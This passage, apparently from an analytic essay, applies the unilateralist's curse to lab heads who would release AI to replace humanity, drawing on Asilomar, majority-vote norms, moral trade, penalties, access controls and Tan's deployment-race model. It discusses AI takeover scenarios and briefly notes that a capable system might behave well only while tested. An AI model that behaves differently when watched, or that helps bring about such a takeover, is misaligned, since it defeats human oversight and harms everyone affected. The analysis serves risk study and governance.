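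The second assessment has to be independent. If both teams used the same flawed theory of consciousness, the second assessment would leave her at 39 per cent. For the reasons Crawford and Sobel give, she would also want assessors who did not care what the answer was, or whose work she could check.

Conditional successionists have their own reasons to demand such checks. In the earlier example of ten such laboratories, the chance that at least one wrongly judged its system to be conscious was about 40 per cent. If each also needed a second, independent team with the same 5 per cent error rate to agree, that chance would fall to about 2.5 per cent, so the heads of all ten would want the second check.

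But there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in machines, so the 70 per cent accuracy in the example may be optimistic. Evidence about a successor's other qualities, such as whether it would be cruel, may be easier to get, although a capable system might behave well only while being tested. A negative result may also only postpone replacement, since a conditional successionist who learns that one system is unconscious can try to build a conscious one.

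People who would accept a handover for humanity's sake have the most to learn from other laboratories, because they are all estimating the same value. The head of the first laboratory to build a powerful enough system could not treat the lack of other handovers as a sign that others thought it unwise, because nobody else would have faced the choice yet. She would have to ask the others, or imagine what they would decide with her evidence.

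An unconditional successionist has much less to learn, since evidence about consciousness is irrelevant to her. She resembles the partisans in Kim and Fey's model, who vote for the same candidate whatever the state of the world. She would have a reason to wait if she learned that her system was likely to break down soon after taking over, or that a more intelligent successor would be ready in a year. Her critics might gain some time by convincing her of either, but she would use that time to build a better replacement for humanity.

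## Votes, norms and other reasons to hold back

An unconditional successionist may accept every fact her critics put to her and still want to release her system. Under moral deference, she can keep her view but must let others decide what happens. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Most people do something like this when they obey a law they think is wrong.

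### Three norms for letting others decide

The curse arises because each actor gets a separate chance to take the step. Any norm that leaves the group with a single decision therefore removes it, as long as everybody follows the norm. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of letting the tallest actor decide. She is as likely to be wrong as anyone else, but the group no longer acts on its highest estimate. Because she might be badly biased, and few people would accept such a rule, they suggest three norms with better prospects:

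1. Defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse.
2. Promote a majority vote among the actors able to take the step, and defer to the result.
3. Take the step only if you judge that a majority of those actors would vote for it.

The table compares several rules for five actors who share a goal and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

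| Rule | Chance of taking a bad step (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average the estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A vote works well because its result depends on the middle opinion and not the highest one, which protects against unusual values just as well as against errors. In the earlier example, where about 9 per cent of laboratory heads were successionists, there was a 38 per cent chance that at least one of five heads was a successionist. The chance that at least three were, which would give them a majority, was only about 0.7 per cent. A small minority of successionists would therefore have little effect if everybody obeyed the vote.

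Existing institutions can be informal. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help develop biological weapons, and a group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped. They also point out that there is often no international law to defer to. If every AI laboratory obeyed its own country's laws, the government with the most favourable view of AGI would probably be the first to allow it, and the curse would then apply to governments.

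An actor can imagine a vote without communicating with anyone, which is useful when discussing the step would itself be dangerous. But she gains nothing from it if she predicts other people's views from her own. If she thinks the step is worth +0.2, she will expect the others' estimates to be scattered around +0.2, and so expect most of them to favour it. The norm helps only if she realises that she is unusually optimistic. A successionist may find the vote easier to predict than an honest optimist does, because she probably knows that most people do not want machines to replace them. But she still needs a reason to care about the result.

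### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes how Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. After another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns about the next stage, Berg paused the work. By the summer of 1973, new methods had made such experiments much easier. Many laboratories might soon have been able to create a dangerous organism, and one escape could have harmed people everywhere.

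A committee led by Berg responded with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small loops of DNA found in bacteria. The pause would last until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee admitted that it had little experimental evidence of danger and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the new methods, also signed.

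Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end it. They voted overwhelmingly to resume the research under strict guidelines. Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the letter, voted against the organisers' statement, as did Joshua Lederberg.

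Participants disagreed mainly about how dangerous the experiments were. Nobody wanted to start an epidemic, and Berg writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that they also all wanted the science to move forward and didn't want to leave other people to set the rules. The moratorium delayed only some experiments, for about seven months. The most confident scientists turned out to be right about the risk, since Berg reports hundreds of millions of later experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

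Their values did differ somewhat. Grace mentions a significant minority who believed, as a moral principle, that nobody should ever constrain science. The universal pause suggests that people can comply with a norm even if they reject the thinking behind it. But those scientists had other reasons to pause, including the fear that governments would otherwise impose harsher rules.

Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes such as that over embryonic stem cells, where people hold nearly irreconcilable ethical and religious views. He thinks compromise there may be possible only through politics and majority rule. The dispute about whether machines should replace humanity looks more like the stem-cell dispute than the one about recombinant DNA. A successionist who observed a moratorium until AI was safe for people would also be waiting for something she might not want.

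Successes like Asilomar are uncommon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development. Self-governance seems more likely when the field is small, the risk is salient, the government looks ready to step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. If AGI becomes cheap enough for many people to build, the field will no longer be small, and most builders may not need approval from a journal or a large company.

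### When only well-meaning actors comply

A norm can reduce honest mistakes even if not everyone follows it. In the earlier example of a hundred actors who all shared the goal of human welfare, the chance that someone would wrongly take the step was 12.6 per cent. If ninety of them promised to hold back and kept their promise, the chance would fall to 1.3 per cent.

But when each of the 100 actors had a 1 per cent chance of being a successionist, restraint by every well-meaning actor lowered the chance that someone acted only slightly, from 67.3 to 62.5 per cent. If the successionists held back instead, and everyone else carried on as before, the chance would fall to about 12.5 per cent, even though the group contains only one successionist on average.

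A voluntary norm therefore appeals most to the people who least need restraining. It could make matters worse if careful developers stopped working on AGI and left the field to people who ignored the norm. That risk is a good reason not to rely on careful developers' restraint alone, though it would hardly justify their releasing something dangerous themselves.

### Who should get a vote

A vote among the actors who could take the step is easy to organise, since there may be only a few of them. But successionists may be more common among these actors than in the population. If three of five laboratory heads were successionists, they could outvote the other two and approve humanity's replacement.

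Letting everyone affected vote would solve this problem. Bostrom and colleagues also mention giving a vote to anyone whose ability to evaluate the step is above some threshold. Experts may well be better at judging whether people could control an AI system, but it is less clear that they are better at judging whether people should give up control of the world. An electorate suited to correcting factual errors may not have the authority to settle a conflict of values.

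Another problem is an actor who will ignore the result. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead regardless. If it votes, it can help decide what the other four do without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it seems fairer and might encourage nations to accept future votes.

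A successionist laboratory head could be in the fifth nation's position. Excluding her would keep her from influencing people who intend to comply, but she could still go ahead with the release. She could also promise to obey the vote and break the promise if she lost. The organisers might therefore ask each participant to give up something in advance, such as sole control over their computers, to make the promise hard to break.

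Successionists might object that even a vote of all humanity leaves out the future AI minds with the most to gain. But if those minds could vote, the result would depend on who could make the most voters. In the earlier example, a release harmed a hundred people and created a thousand machines. The machines would outnumber the people by ten to one, and a builder who still lost could create more of them. She could also design them to want whatever she wanted.

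The machines would also exist only if the release went ahead, so nobody could ask them beforehand. Future people can't vote either, but many of us think their interests should count. Voters could take AI minds' interests into account by considering how well those minds would live, or by appointing someone to argue for them. AI systems that already exist and can suffer would have a stronger claim than hypothetical ones, but being owed decent treatment wouldn't necessarily entitle them to decide who runs the world.

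### Moral uncertainty and fairness

If everyone votes and the successionist loses, she might still comply because she is unsure of her own moral views. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that releasing her system would be good, with a value of +10, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be a terrible wrong, with a value of −40. The expected value of release is then −5, so she should hold back even though she thinks release is probably right. Waiting also leaves her free to release the system later, while a release may be impossible to undo.

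This reasoning can also favour release. If she thinks the successors could be so numerous and happy that success would be worth +1,000, a 5 per cent chance of being right gives release an expected value of +12. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure the demands of different moral views on a single scale. Moral uncertainty therefore gives a successionist a reason to comply only if she gives the possible wrong enough weight against the possible gain, and that reason is one for caution in general, which applies whatever the result of the vote.

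Fairness is a more direct reason to respect the vote. Other people could also take drastic steps alone, such as a laboratory head who wants to use the first AGI to prevent anyone from ever building a conscious machine. A successionist would want him to accept a vote against his plan, so it seems unfair for her to exempt herself. She may also have relied on the restraint of people who could have sabotaged her laboratory.

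But a successionist who expects to lose every vote may doubt that the arrangement is fair to her, since she would always be the one to give way. And if she cares only about outcomes, she may consider fairness trivial compared with the future of intelligence.

Bostrom and colleagues say that people with many different moral theories could accept norms like theirs. A rule consequentialist, for example, thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if they were generally accepted. A successionist who reasoned this way might support a rule against acting alone, because it would also restrain people who wanted to destroy both humans and machines. But she would count the machines' welfare, so she might prefer a rule with an exception for creating good successors.

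### Trading with people who hold other moral views

A successionist might also comply in return for something she wants. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, argues that people with different moral views can make deals that each thinks are morally better than no deal. The reference entry *Moral trade* gives the example of Paul, who agrees to become a vegetarian if Greg gives 1 per cent of his income to charities that fight poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better, because Greg cares more about Paul's diet and Paul cares more about poverty.

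A successionist and her critics might agree to a compromise in which people keep control of the Earth, machines may eventually settle distant parts of space, and governments protect any AI systems that can suffer. Suppose full succession is worth 100 to her, the compromise is worth 60, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If acting alone succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 100p, so she does better by complying when p is below 0.6.

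Suppose that acting alone also brings an expected penalty of 20, perhaps because she would probably lose her company or go to prison. The expected value of acting alone falls to 100p − 20, so complying is better if p is below 0.8. With a penalty above 40, she would comply even if success were certain.

But she may face the penalty only if she fails, since no court could punish her if her AI system took control of the world. With a penalty of 100 for failure, acting alone has an expected value of 100p − 100(1 − p). This also makes compliance worthwhile when p is below 0.8, but no finite penalty of this kind would deter someone certain to succeed.

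The table includes another successionist, for whom any future that people control is worth nothing, so the compromise offers her no gain.

| What the compromise is worth to her | Complies without a penalty if p is below | Complies with an expected penalty of 20 if p is below | Complies with a penalty of 100 for failure only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | never complies | 0.2 | 0.5 |

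A successionist who puts no value on a compromise will try to release her system if she has any chance of success, unless someone can punish her. Trade works best with people who have several aims, or who want machines to flourish but do not mind if humans flourish too.

Even a willing successionist needs to believe that her critics will keep the bargain. If she thinks the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the compromise is worth 30 to her, and she will comply without a penalty only if p is below 0.3. Her critics have the same worry, because she could accept concessions now and release a system later. A deal about what happens in distant parts of space over thousands of years would be especially hard to enforce.

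Offering deals to people who can cause disasters may also encourage others to make threats. A laboratory head with no interest in succession could claim to want it so that governments would pay her to hold back. The terms would favour whoever seemed most likely to bring it about alone, so laboratories would gain by becoming more dangerous. It therefore seems safer to offer things worth doing anyway, such as research on whether machines can suffer, than to pay people to give up a threat.

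### Penalties and denial of access

If nobody could punish a developer after a release, the penalty could be collected in advance. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that AI developers deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment. A developer would forfeit the money by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. This might deter someone who wanted profit, but it would do less to restrain a successionist who expected money to be meaningless once machines were in charge, or who was willing to die for the outcome.

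Restricting access would lower p, the chance of success, for everyone, whatever they value. Governments could control the supply of advanced chips, or a laboratory could require several people to approve the use of its most capable system. In the example with a compromise worth 60, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.5 would make the successionist comply. A successionist who puts no value on a compromise would still try when p is 0.05, but 95 per cent of her attempts would fail.

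These measures can make someone hold back even if she doesn't accept the principle of conformity. A person who follows that principle holds back because she cares about the common good and recognises that acting alone is a poor way to serve it. If she is instead held back by a bargain or the fear of a penalty, she may think the group has no authority over her, and she would have no reason to keep holding back if she found a way to avoid detection or no longer needed what the bargain gave her.

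Both kinds of restraint played a part in the history of recombinant DNA. Nobody enforced the moratorium, but the guidelines that followed were a condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of this research in the United States. Grace also describes a talk at Asilomar by the law professor Roger Dworkin, who explained how scientists might be liable if their experiments hurt anyone. The talk frightened many of the participants and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Companies did not depend on the NIH and were free to ignore the guidelines, but they followed them too, apparently because of social pressure and their own incentives.

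A scientist who refused to follow the guidelines could lose her grant, but a successionist with her own money and computers would not depend on one. Others could deny her access to what she needed only if they controlled resources she could not easily replace.

### Whether conformity suppresses useful dissent

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues assume that most other people with access to the documents did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept the documents secret.

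Many people we now admire defied most of their peers. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands when much of the medical profession rejected the idea, and Harriet Tubman broke the law to help people escape from slavery. Dissenters already face ridicule, lost careers and sometimes prison, so a further norm against acting alone could stop more good steps than bad ones. When a step is obviously dangerous, opponents can object to the danger itself without a general argument for conformity.

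Bostrom and his co-authors accept that following their principle might not have improved history overall. They suggest we may remember brave successes better than failures. They also think Ellsberg might have won a vote among a larger group, since the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might have supported him.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm. People in earlier centuries may have deferred to authority far too much, and the curse may have happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. In that case, whether to remove the curse now depends on whether people still defer too much. They compare correcting only one of two opposite biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They think the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment,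 partly because scientists now win prizes for originality.

This reply seems reasonable for AI laboratories, which reward people for being first. It is less convincing inside a laboratory, where an employee who thinks her employer is about to do something dangerous may still feel strong pressure to stay quiet. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that conformity could help powerful groups coordinate. If most laboratory heads were successionists, a norm of deferring to the majority of heads would help them replace humanity, and we would want someone to defy it.

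Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to make its own decision, whereas a successionist who compared herself to him would be making the decision for the public, perhaps permanently. Including everyone affected in the electorate makes his case look better, but it probably makes hers look worse unless the electorate also includes machines that do not exist yet. A successful release might also leave no one alive to object, while people who disagreed with Ellsberg could go on arguing with him.

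Tubman is a better comparison for the successionist, because the people she helped had no say in the laws that enslaved them. A majority of voters can wrong those who have no vote, and human voters might do this to conscious machines. But enslaved people already existed and were suffering. If a laboratory were torturing conscious AI systems, someone who leaked the evidence could reasonably claim to be following Tubman's example. Her example would not justify replacing humanity to create machines that nobody had yet wronged.

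Moral deference also leaves a successionist free to publish her arguments, campaign for AI rights and try to win the next vote, as long as she doesn't impose the outcome she wants. If critics tried to stop her from speaking too, they would lose the benefit of hearing her arguments and give her a better reason to work in secret.

### Stopping someone who will not conform

If one laboratory head refuses to follow a norm, others may each feel entitled to act alone to stop her. They might sabotage her computers, leak her plans or race to build AGI before she does. But each could be wrong about her intentions, which creates a new unilateralist situation.

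Suppose that twenty people could each sabotage a laboratory whose head does not intend to replace humanity. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking in the mistaken belief that the head does, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 64 per cent. The attack might damage useful safety research or provoke retaliation. People who expected such attacks would also have a reason to hide their work, which would make honest laboratories harder to tell from dangerous ones.

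The principle of conformity applies to unilaterally blocking a step as well as to taking one, so a potential saboteur should also ask what other well-meaning people would decide. Ideally, she would give her evidence to a government or another body with authority to act. This may be impossible if a release is minutes away, and it is hard to believe that someone with overwhelming evidence should wait for a committee. But the exception should be narrow, since switching off a system that is about to take control is easier to justify than attacking a laboratory because its head once praised successionism.

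Building AGI first is the most dangerous form of pre-emption, since it could cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because of a German threat he later thought he had overestimated.

### The race to deploy first

Tan models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner and π the chance that it is safe. Deployment costs the leader I, and an unsafe system causes a loss of D to both sides, whoever deployed it. The other country, the follower, gets a share S of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are

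leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country wants to deploy first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so that loss doesn't affect the comparison. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), each country wants to go first whenever V is above I/π.

For example, suppose V is 100, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each country would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. With the other values unchanged, a country wants to go first if V is above 12.5, but the leader gains overall only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse potential disaster widens the region without making either country less eager to lead.

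This result depends on what each country thinks will happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the other country then deploys a system that is just as likely to cause disaster. If each country were confident that the other would not deploy, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying would be worth −130, so a larger disaster would deter them after all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the decision before a race has started and, as Tan acknowledges, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the possible loss is large enough.

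In another version of the model, each country believes its own system is safer than its rival's. This gives it an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the harm a disaster would do and the π terms are the chances the country gives each system of being safe. If D is 1,000 and a country gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, the premium is 100. Doubling the harm doubles the premium. Tan describes this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, and cites public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of the same reasoning.

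Tan's model differs somewhat from the original curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, while the saviour premium exists only because the value seems to depend on who takes it. Their actors take a bad step because they think it is good, whereas Tan's may know that deployment is worse than having no AGI and deploy anyway because they expect someone else to do so. People are also less likely to take a more harmful step in the original model, but in Tan's a worse disaster makes each self-styled saviour more eager to go first.

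The two ideas overlap. Two countries cannot both be right that their own system is safer, and the country that most overrates its system's safety will have the strongest reason to hurry. Something similar happened with recombinant DNA. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser of the Asilomar conference, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Better evidence about each system's safety could reduce this error, as it does in the original curse.

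The model changes for a successionist, because she would not regard machines taking over as a loss. Suppose an unsafe system is one that replaces humanity, and she values that outcome at +1,000 whoever causes it. The other numbers stay the same.

| Actor | Gain from deploying if the rival would otherwise deploy | Gain from deploying if nobody else would |
|---|---|---|
| Head who wants people to stay in control | +70 | −130 |
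| Successionist | +70 | +270 |

During a race, an ordinary lab head and a successionist have the same reason to deploy first, so an observer could not tell them apart. Once everyone else agrees to stop, the ordinary head wants to stop too, but the successionist has even more to gain by deploying, because nobody else will bring about humanity's replacement.

Tan's other main proposal is to share the benefits of AGI, which works well when rivals fear losing. With the numbers above, giving the follower about 49 per cent would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two countries combined. But a successionist with no rival who would pre-empt her would still gain 230 by deploying, even if she had to give away half of the benefits.

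Tan also suggests monitoring, so that each side can see how close the other is to AGI. A country that knew its rival was years away could spend longer on safety, but one that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. For ordinary competitors, combining monitoring with shared benefits could remove much of the reason to rush. Monitoring a successionist would only reveal what she was about to do, so it would help only if someone had the authority and means to stop her.
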